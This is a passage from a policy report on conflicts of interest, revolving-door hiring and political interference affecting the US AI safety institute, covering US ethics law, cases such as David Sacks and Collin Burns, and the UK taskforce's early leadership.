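The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. The law, as reproduced in NIH's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), forbids officials to take part "personally and substantially", including by giving advice, in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. It also treats some others' interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, an outside employer, and any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. An offender can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the offence was wilful.

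A particular matter is one that focuses on specific companies or a small, identifiable group of them. Testing one company's unreleased model very probably qualifies. Guidance for the few developers of frontier models might too, but general advice on using AI safely probably wouldn't. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires that the matter also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances.

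An official with a financial interest in a matter normally has to recuse, or stay out of it. Selling the asset (divestment) removes the conflict, and the government can let officials postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in safe assets such as Treasury bonds. Some mutual funds and securities are exempt, as listed in Lexaris' *5 CFR Part 2640*. The limit for the small shareholdings exemption has long been $15,000, but the exemption covers only publicly traded companies.

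The last possibility is a waiver. The official must first disclose the interest in full. The person responsible for the appointment can then certify in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Anyone can ask to see the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it.

A separate regulation on impartiality covers ties to former employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the official to take part if its need for them outweighs that concern. The period is two years if the company made the official a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that they might join the government.

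Another criminal law, section 207, permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility in their last year in government. The most senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. But a tester can go straight to work for the company whose model they tested, and can generally advise it behind the scenes.

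The rules deal with shares much better than with the other ties. They treat a prospective job as a conflict once an official starts looking for one, but they can't cover an official who hopes for a job and hasn't acted on it. Friendship with a former colleague doesn't automatically require recusal, and the impartiality period usually ends after a year, even if the official's loyalty lasts longer.

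### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose a researcher leaves Company A for a two-year post at the US institute. Company A is private and lets her keep shares that will vest, or become fully hers, over those two years. They are worth $200,000 a year, slightly more than the highest salary the institute can pay. (Federal law generally bars outside employers from topping up an official's salary, so Company A would have to show that the shares reward past work.)

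The institute then asks her to evaluate Company A's new model. A bad result could delay its release and lower the value of her shares, so she has to recuse herself. The exemption for small holdings doesn't cover shares in a private company, and an official could hardly certify that $400,000 is too little to matter to someone on her salary. She can't sell her unvested shares, and giving them up would cost her about two years' pay. Company A could instead pay her for them early, but if this counted as a special payment, it would bar her from matters involving the company for her whole term.

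Next, the institute asks her to evaluate a model from Company B, a close rival. If she finds the model dangerous, some of Company B's customers may switch to Company A. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide to the statute, requires a "close causal link" between the matter and her interest. An ethics official might find that link if the two companies dominate the market, but probably not if they have many competitors.

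Company B may object to her regardless of what the ethics official decides, because it would be showing an unreleased model to someone who might return to Company A. The law forbids her to reveal trade secrets that she learns in government, but she would still know them if she went back.

How much recusals weaken a small institute depends mostly on how broad they are. Suppose an institute has ten people who can lead an evaluation. Three came from Company A, three from Company B, and four from universities or elsewhere in NIST. Only the six from the companies have built a frontier model. The table shows who could still evaluate Company A's model if all ten followed the same rule.

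| Staff must recuse from | Evaluators left | Of whom have built a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Their former company | 7 | 3, all from Company B |
| Their former company and its rivals | 4 | None |

The narrower rule leaves a workable team, though its most experienced members all used to work for Company A's rival. The broader rule excludes everyone who has built a frontier model, so a reassuring result from the remaining team would be hard to trust.

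A recusal can extend beyond the company an official has ties to. After Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, his recusal covered every company's models. Section 208 treats the interests of an organisation that an official helps to direct as the official's own, so recusing himself only from OpenAI matters might not have been enough.

Recusal also removes people from the work they know best. The researcher may be the only person at the institute who knows how Company A built its safeguards. While she holds the shares, she can't advise the testers, because advice counts as taking part. If she gave up the shares, the institute could authorise her to answer her colleagues' questions while someone else ran the test and wrote the findings.

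### Officials on somebody else's payroll

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments, but not from companies. The first assignment is usually for up to two years. The lending organisation usually keeps paying the staff, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost.

Ben Buchanan came from Georgetown University to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. Georgetown continued to pay him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. He helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

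Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so his views needn't have come from his centre's funder.

This case shows a gap in section 208. An official on loan from Georgetown has to stay out of matters that would affect Georgetown's finances, because Georgetown is still the official's employer. But the law doesn't treat the financial interests of Georgetown's donors as the official's own. Moskovitz addressed part of this problem in 2025, when he gave his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

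Philanthropically funded fellowships use the same Act. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, runs the best known of them. In 2023 Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including one who had joined a Senate office directly from OpenAI. Horizon later placed fellows in the Commerce Department too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that enforces them.

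Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows in Congress shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. However, Bordelon found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

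Both men may be partly right, because a fellowship can attract people who already share a particular view without telling them what to think. Zwetsloot also said he hoped such programmes would become unnecessary once government offices had enough experts of their own.

### Ted Cruz's investigation

Cruz's July 2024 letter to Raimondo was one of four; the others went to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Cruz asked the Commerce Department to name everyone working there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or as a special government employee, describe their duties and provide the written agreements behind their posts.

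Cruz argued that big AI companies were shaping policy. He cited reports that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded staff in the White House science office.

Moskovitz and Schmidt have made fortunes from technology companies, but their philanthropies are separate organisations. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, had already answered a similar charge in Bordelon's article. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the organisation or the people it funded, and argued that rules for frontier models would cost large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that one such rule, requiring a licence to develop advanced AI, would be hardest on smaller companies because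 only large ones could afford to comply.

The letter also mixed up different kinds of ties. The Senate Commerce Committee published it with two examples of officials close to dominant companies, Christiano and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz did not claim that an outside organisation paid either man's salary. Their possible conflict was loyalty to a former employer, which a ban on externally paid staff would not have addressed.

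Cruz had a stronger case about secrecy. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel agency didn't know how often the government used the Act. The auditor also saw advantages in the programme. Cruz asked for replies by 15 July 2024, but none of the four agencies seems to have published one. They could have answered much of his letter at little cost by publishing a list of borrowed staff and their funders.

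### David Sacks and the 130-day limit

A special government employee is a temporary official whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Such officials can keep a private job. Steve Davis, for example, helped lead the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort while he was chief executive of Elon Musk's Boring Company (Fortune, 2025). Special government employees can also take private pay for their time in government, but section 208 applies to them as it does to other officials.

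The most prominent example in AI policy was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In March 2025 the White House gave him an ethics waiver for general matters concerning digital assets, which The Lever quotes in *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

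Sacks sold his AI-related holdings in companies including Amazon, Meta and xAI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham" because they lacked rigorous analysis. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that his financial disclosure form wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check the facts behind the cryptocurrency waiver.

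In September 2025, Warren and seven colleagues wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. Sacks left the role in March 2026. An administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell (2026), who writes in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks had reached the limit over non-consecutive days.

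Both accounts of the days Sacks worked could be true. A limit of 130 days a year lets an adviser work two and a half days a week all year. It reduces the adviser's time in government but does little to reduce their influence. Sacks then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

An AI institute could use the same status to bring in a company engineer for a few weeks of testing. That would be quick and cheap, but the engineer would be a government tester and a company employee at the same time. The institute could reasonably have such engineers design tests that it runs on many models, but it would be hard to defend having them judge one company's model.

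### Moves between government and the companies

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The testing agreements of 2024 gave the institute access it would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI signed one as well as Anthropic, so her later job is not evidence that she favoured Anthropic. But a director who has to negotiate with companies that may later employ her will always be suspected of favouring them.

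Thomas Lind was head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Lind's planned departure as a further loss of technical expertise for the administration. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House* says he left that month for a job at OpenAI. Freedom Bunker (2026), citing Axios, says he left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

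If an official negotiates for a job with OpenAI while still in office, section 208 treats OpenAI's financial interests as his own. Cairncross sat in on talks that June about a government order against Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Neither article says that Lind worked on that dispute or when he first spoke to OpenAI about a job, so the move alone does not show a breach.

OpenAI has hired other former officials. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, told Axios that he would lead a team working on the company's policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In November, OpenAI made Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, its senior counsellor for national security modernisation, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role*, 2026).

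People have also moved from companies into government. Collin Burns came from Anthropic to lead the US institute, and the White House later removed him. The Hindustan Times article on Cairncross reported that President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, a cybersecurity officer at the software company Palantir, to lead the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

These cases came to light because the people were prominent, so they aren't evidence of how common such moves are. In these cases, the companies hired people who knew how government works, while the US institute hired Christiano and Burns for their knowledge of models. The bigger risk in moves like Kelly's or Ball's is therefore that an official might favour a possible employer in an agreement or policy, rather than that someone would soften a test result.

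### What happens in other fields

Researchers call the movement of people between regulators and industry the revolving door. They have studied it most closely in finance, where records of individual decisions allow comparisons.

The study closest to the work of an AI institute concerns credit analysts, who publish judgements about whether companies can repay their debts. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, examined analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies' ratings would suggest. Their ratings of other companies showed no such inflation.

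Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found something similar among technical staff in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Patent examiners in the United States granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to firms that might have hired them but never did, so recusal from a known future employer wouldn't prevent it. The patents granted through this leniency were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

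Other studies found that people who go on to work in industry can be stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator through 284 civil cases. Overall, those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the regulator had enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of the opposite.

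People with ties to AI companies may also be better at evaluating them. Elisabeth Kempf found in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. The banks may have just hired the best analysts, but an institute that barred its staff from later joining AI companies might still lose the people it most wants.

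There is less evidence about people who come from industry. In a 1979 study of the US broadcasting regulator, William Gormley found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were somewhat more likely to side with the industry, but that political party predicted commissioners' votes better than a broadcasting background did.

AI evaluations differ from all of these decisions because outsiders can rarely tell afterwards whether a tester was right. They can eventually see whether a bond defaults, but an institute may give its findings only to the company. A lenient tester would therefore be less likely to be exposed than a lenient credit analyst, and a rigorous one would have less chance to build a public reputation.

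### A ban or narrower rules?

A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for an AI company in the past two years would be simple and easy for the public to understand. It would remove most conflicts of interest from shares and weaken old loyalties. But an engineer who had waited two years would know models that the companies had already replaced. The ban would also do nothing about staff hoping for a future job at an AI company, which is the tie with the clearest evidence of harm.

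Disclosure is much less burdensome but doesn't remove the bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested its effect in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and participants didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it. The US institute's staff file their disclosures confidentially, so readers can't use them to judge how far to discount the institute's findings.

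Recusal and mixed teams work better together than alone. Recusal keeps former Company A staff from evaluating Company A's model, and a mixed team keeps former Company B staff from judging it by themselves. Each evaluation could include someone from a rival company and someone who has worked for neither company, with a written protocol for what counts as a failure. An institute with three suitable people could hardly manage this, which is another reason a small budget threatens independence.

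The US institute would probably do best with strict rules on financial ties and more flexible ones on past employment. Nobody who evaluates models would hold shares in a company that builds them. New staff would take no part in evaluating their former employer's models for a year, except to answer colleagues' technical questions, and the institute would publish every waiver. It could also bar lead evaluators from joining a company for six months after testing its models. That rule would deter some applicants who already face a large pay cut, so the institute might have to pay people during the wait.

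## What happens when political leaders remove or bypass an institute's leaders?

Political leaders can replace an institute's officials, make its staff answer to someone else, or keep its findings from the public. The Trump administration has used or tried to use all of these powers over the US institute since January 2025. In November 2026, the institute still had no permanent director.

### A departure, a planned cull and a new name

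Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, weeks after Trump's inauguration. The institute was not represented at the international AI summit in Paris that month, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

Soon afterward, news reports said that the administration planned to dismiss about 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, including many at the institute. Federal employees on probation have little protection against dismissal, and most of the institute's staff were new because it was only fifteen months old. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes the advocacy group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, who pointed out that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. Dismissing the newest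 staff would therefore have hurt the institute much more than NIST's older laboratories, whether or not anyone meant to target it.

Green-Lowe was reacting to a plan that nobody had yet confirmed. The institute survived. Paul Christiano stayed, and the staff kept testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that year. It is much less clear how many colleagues they lost. The figure of 500 is what the administration reportedly considered, not a count of actual dismissals.

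NIST was also short of settled leaders. The slides that Burkhardt showed the agency's advisers in June 2025 name eight officials, and seven of them, including Burkhardt himself, were only acting. (One slide lists recent changes of leadership, so it probably exaggerates the share across the whole agency.)

On 27 May, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told an awards ceremony what he wanted from the institute. He said companies wanted a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two days later, Axios reported that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and that a draft press release gave it largely the same duties as before. The name Lutnick announced on 3 June was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety".

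The new mission also narrowed the institute's work. The duties NIST lists include leading "unclassified evaluations", which leaves classified testing to other agencies. The institute concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so its staff have less room to study the speculative dangers that critics of Christiano's appointment complained about.

### Collin Burns's four days

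In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. According to his LinkedIn profile, he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. It was an awkward time to hire from Anthropic. The company had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration was fighting the company in court, MeriTalk reports. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's Mythos model.

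The Washington Post reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A June Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that some officials attributed his removal to the feud with the company.

In the Commerce Department's gentler version, the administration changed its mind about a candidate rather than removing an established director. Mitchell (2026) reports in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave the institute,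 and a note at the end records the change.

The two accounts can mostly be reconciled, because the department said who replaced Burns but not why it wanted someone else, and the Post supplied a reason. They may differ on timing. MeriTalk puts Fall's selection a week after the Post's report, which would be too late for the department's version, although NIST may have been confirming a choice it had already made. The Post's account seems the more likely explanation, because it gives a motive and the Journal found officials who believed it. But it relies on unnamed sources, and the White House could have had other reasons too.

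If the Post is right, the White House's surprise is odd, because Burns's employer was on his public profile. Either the Commerce Department had not consulted the White House, or nobody at the White House had checked the profile.

According to the reports, Burns's problem was his former employer's quarrel with the administration. The White House could have properly objected to him on other grounds, because the one-year rule on impartiality could have kept him from working on Mythos, the model that most worried the government. A department that considered this before hiring him might reasonably have chosen someone else, but the same objection would have applied equally to a researcher from OpenAI.

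Burns gave up his job at Anthropic to become director, a post he held for four days. Neither MeriTalk nor Mitchell reports the terms on which he left Anthropic, but leaving could have cost him a lot of money. If he had shares that vested evenly over four years, he would have forfeited about two-thirds of them by leaving after about sixteen months. Conflict-of-interest law would also have made it very hard for him to keep the rest while running tests on AI companies' models.

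### Chris Fall and an acting successor

Fall, who had spent a career managing government science, took over that month. In early May the institute announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models. Fall called independent and rigorous measurement science essential for understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). White House officials then had the institute take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, the Journal reported.

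Fall resigned in July. Neither Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* nor MeriTalk gives a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

Some evidence supports this. Raman took office only on 30 June, so he must have started looking for a new director almost immediately. But the department's statement in April called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. A temporary appointment would also have been a strange way to steady an institute that had just lost its director. Fall may have objected to the White House's treatment of the institute's public work, but no source says so.

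MeriTalk counts Fall as the second director to resign within three months, because Burns also formally resigned. That count groups the two departures together, even though the White House reportedly told Burns to leave and Fall may have finished a temporary job.

Raman became acting director and kept his job running NIST. The institute receives about half a percent of NIST's budget. Raman presumably gives it a much larger share of his time than that, but he can't give it the attention of a full-time director. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", Axios reported. It had not done so by 8 November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* appeared.

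### The halt to publication

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was director, Trump signed the executive order his officials had been preparing. It required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Those officials would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, summarised these provisions in a letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

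A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The institute could still test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the institute.

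The Journal's sources were anonymous, and a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said many agencies were working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work. But the halt probably happened, since Budd wrote to the White House about the reports, and AP later reported that Congress had begun in August to ask why the assessments had stopped.

The halt was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released a summary on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's article. The staff found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model six months older, and that its skill at cyberattacks matched that of one from four months earlier. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved this report individually. The report was still the item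 under "News and Updates" on the institute's page in late November, so the halt seems to have lasted, at least for assessments of American models.

CAISI had probably published fewer evaluations before the halt than some accounts suggest. Budd's letter and NIST's recent pages point to only three published assessments, all of Chinese models, though there may be others. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in a tracker that criticises the administration, says that the institute had already published more than 40, but its main source, the Journal article, doesn't give that figure. Forty is much more plausible as the number of evaluations the institute had completed, most of which it would have shared with companies in confidence.

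If so, the halt took away fewer existing reports than The Standing suggests. The bigger loss may be the reports the institute could have published on American models as its access to them grew.

Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask the White House to reverse the order. He asked that the institute continue its work alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He thought publication helped American companies, partly because it warned them about weaknesses in Chinese models.

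OpenAI also defended the institute. In early June it called for the government to give the institute more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the institute was capable of sophisticated testing. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the institute, however good its testing was. The company had worked with it since the Biden administration and could stop cooperating if it wished, while security officials who judged its models in secret might delay a release.

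### Moving the institute's leaders towards the White House

By 30 September, NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had adopted Trump's preferred term, and the institute's new name, CAISSI, reflected the same change. A few days later Trump chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has no authority in statute, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

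On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the news site that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. If that is right, the White House began to share control around the time Burns was removed, with the commerce secretary's consent. Reuters, which relayed the report, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The three officials' names were not public.

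AP's November account is more modest. AP mentioned the request that officials report informally to a White House office, but did not say that anyone had moved. The request may be a reduced form of the October plan or a first step towards it. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute.

On 19 November, eleven days after AP's article appeared, the White House announced the departure of Cairncross, one of the plan's two managers. Kirsten Davies became acting cyber director, and Matishak notes that a permanent successor will need Senate approval. CISA, which has a role in the new classified testing, may also have to wait for a permanent leader, because senators from both parties have said they will hold up Michael LoSapio's nomination.

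At the end of November, the institute's leaders worked under an acting director at NIST. They may also have had an informal line to the White House, where one of the two officials they might report to was also serving in an acting role. Clayton was above them, coordinating the government's AI work.

### Four levers

These events involve four different powers, and an administration can use any of them without the others.

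| Lever | How the administration used it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chose Fall in place of Burns, then left the post without a permanent holder | Public statements |
| Removal | Asked Burns to resign | Anonymous sources; the department disputes the description |
| Reporting line | Asked staff to report informally to the White House; planned to move three officials there | Anonymous sources |
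| Publication | Stopped the release of most model assessments | Anonymous sources; few new assessments since |

Appointment is the most visible of these powers, because a department has to name its choice and anyone can then look up the person's career. It is also slow to take effect, since a new director needs months to change what the staff test and how they test it.

Political leaders can remove a director quickly, and doing so also influences people who keep their jobs. Any future director will know what happened to Burns and may avoid anything that seems to favour a company the president dislikes.

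A change in reporting line is harder for outsiders to follow, especially if it is informal. Suppose testers conclude that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and an official asks them to write "some help" instead. If the request comes through the director, there will probably be a draft, a comment and someone responsible for the decision. A phone call from a White House office with no formal authority over the institute may leave no record, and the testers would have to guess whether they could refuse.

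An administration affects an institute's findings most directly by controlling their publication. It can then decide what the public learns, even if it leaves the director in place and lets the staff do excellent work.

The June order gave a new task, the classified testing of models' cyber abilities, to other agencies. This bypassed the institute without dismissing anyone and left its leaders with less influence over the most important models.

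### Reasons for political control

Because voters can replace a president but not a model tester, politicians have good reason to control the institute's budget and priorities, and to choose a director who shares those priorities. But accountability to voters is a poor reason for them to control what the staff find, because the institute can't block a product. The president and his officials decide what to do about a model, whatever the staff report. If a tester's verdict could block a product worth billions of dollars, elected leaders would have a strong claim to supervise the tester closely.

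Secrecy weakens the argument further, because voters can hold a president responsible for ignoring a warning about a dangerous model only if they learn about the warning. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that such decisions have immense public consequences and that officials should explain them in public.

A more practical argument for closeness is that it gives testers access to decisions. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, yet the institute's test results seem to have had little effect on those controls. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer. Testers in his office would at least have known what the government was about to decide. AP also reports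 a view that a closer relationship with Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Its allocation was still 10 million dollars in November, but it's too early to judge whether that view is right.

Three senior people are a lot to take from such a small team, though. Officials who moved to the White House would also have less contact with the testers who keep their knowledge up to date, so they could have less to contribute to decisions despite being closer to them.

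The White House's complaint about coordination is also partly justified. In one spring, the Commerce Department chose a director whom the White House wouldn't accept, and the institute announced agreements, then was told by White House officials to take the announcement down. The June order then seemed to some officials to duplicate the institute's work. One office with clear authority could have prevented much of this. But the White House could also have consulted the Commerce Department before signing the order, so the confusion doesn't show that the institute was in the wrong part of government.

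Some findings need to stay secret. A report that explained how a model broke into a hospital's network would help other attackers until the hospital fixed the flaw, and a detailed account of a biological test could be dangerous for much longer. Security agencies are used to handling such material, and Budd accepted that they should be involved. But the GLM-5.2 assessment compared a model's skill at cyberattacks with that of American models, and the comparison could be reported without publishing a usable attack. Secrecy is easier to justify for the methods and details of some tests than for a short statement of what a model can do.

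### What is lost without distance, and what critics only fear

The clearest loss is continuity. Burns, Fall and Raman each led the institute between April and July 2026, and it has had no permanent leader since. The effect on its work is less clear. Staff completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the model's release, the same summer Fall left, so they could evidently still do their jobs. Other staff have also left, but AP does not give their reasons.

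The public has also lost information, although how much depends on what the institute would otherwise have published.

Removing a director probably harms recruitment, but this is unproven. A researcher considering leaving an AI company for the directorship now has to allow for the chance of losing the job within days. Suppose she values a full term at 100 units and would give up pay and shares worth 60 to take the post. If early removal would leave her with nothing, she should accept only if she thinks she has more than a 60% chance of serving the full term. If she put that chance at 80% before Burns's removal and 50% afterwards, she would now refuse.

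Those numbers are invented, but candidates do face this uncertainty, because they can't know which company the administration will be fighting with next year. This could explain the long vacancy. Alternatively, the department may be unable to decide what kind of director it wants, or the White House may prefer to run the institute itself.

Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told AP that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy in the public's interest. Distance from the White House would help with that, but testers could still depend on AI companies. These companies are now promoting private firms that evaluate their safety practices, and AP points out that a company can limit such a firm's access or stop using it. That gives the firm much the same problem as a director whom a president can dismiss at will.

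There is also little evidence so far for another fear, that foreign governments might stop sharing sensitive results with an institute whose findings go straight to the president's advisers. NIST's news list from November 2026 includes joint work between the US and UK institutes, apparently from after May of that year, so Britain had not stopped working with the US institute during the first upheavals. The list doesn't show how freely the two institutes shared their results, and the October plan is too recent to have had much effect.

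Critics' most serious fear is that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Nobody has produced an example from the institute, but this is less reassuring than it would have been in 2025. An outsider would usually detect a change by comparing a published report with other tests of the same model, and the institute now publishes very little.

An administration could also mislead people by choosing which accurate reports to release. If the institute tested ten models and found three dangerous, officials could release five of the seven reassuring reports and hold back the rest. Someone who read all five would think the institute had found no dangerous models. There is no evidence that the administration has done this, and the one assessment it is known to have released since the halt gave GLM-5.2 mixed marks for security. But readers can't rule it out without knowing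 how many reports officials have held back and why.

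## How do institutes in other countries choose their leaders?

The UK institute is at least as close to its head of government as the American one, but no prime minister is known to have removed its director or stopped it from publishing. Custom and political support protect its independence, since no law does. EU law gives more independence, but to a panel of outside experts rather than to the officials who run the EU's AI Office.

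### Ian Hogarth and the 2023 taskforce

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist, to chair it and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the official announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government also promised him the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines under Kate Bingham, also a venture capitalist. This authority lets a taskforce make decisions that would normally have to pass through several layers of officials.

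Hogarth had studied AI at Cambridge, founded the concert service Songkick and co-founded the venture capital firm Plural. The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce* noted that he also co-wrote an annual review of the AI industry. He could follow the field's arguments but hadn't built a frontier model, which is roughly what Collins and Evans mean by interactional expertise.

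Two months before his appointment, he had also warned about AI in a Financial Times essay that called for a slower race towards "God-like AI". His fears resembled Paul Christiano's, yet his appointment seems to have caused much less trouble. One likely reason is that the taskforce was new, so it had no established scientists who might lose money or status to the newcomers. Another is that a chair doesn't run the tests.

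His investments were a more obvious problem. Tech Monitor described him as a long-time investor in AI, and he had held a stake in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. He reportedly agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, which would have removed the most direct conflict. But a partner in a venture firm usually also shares in its funds' profits, and a test of a model can help or hurt start-ups that build on it.

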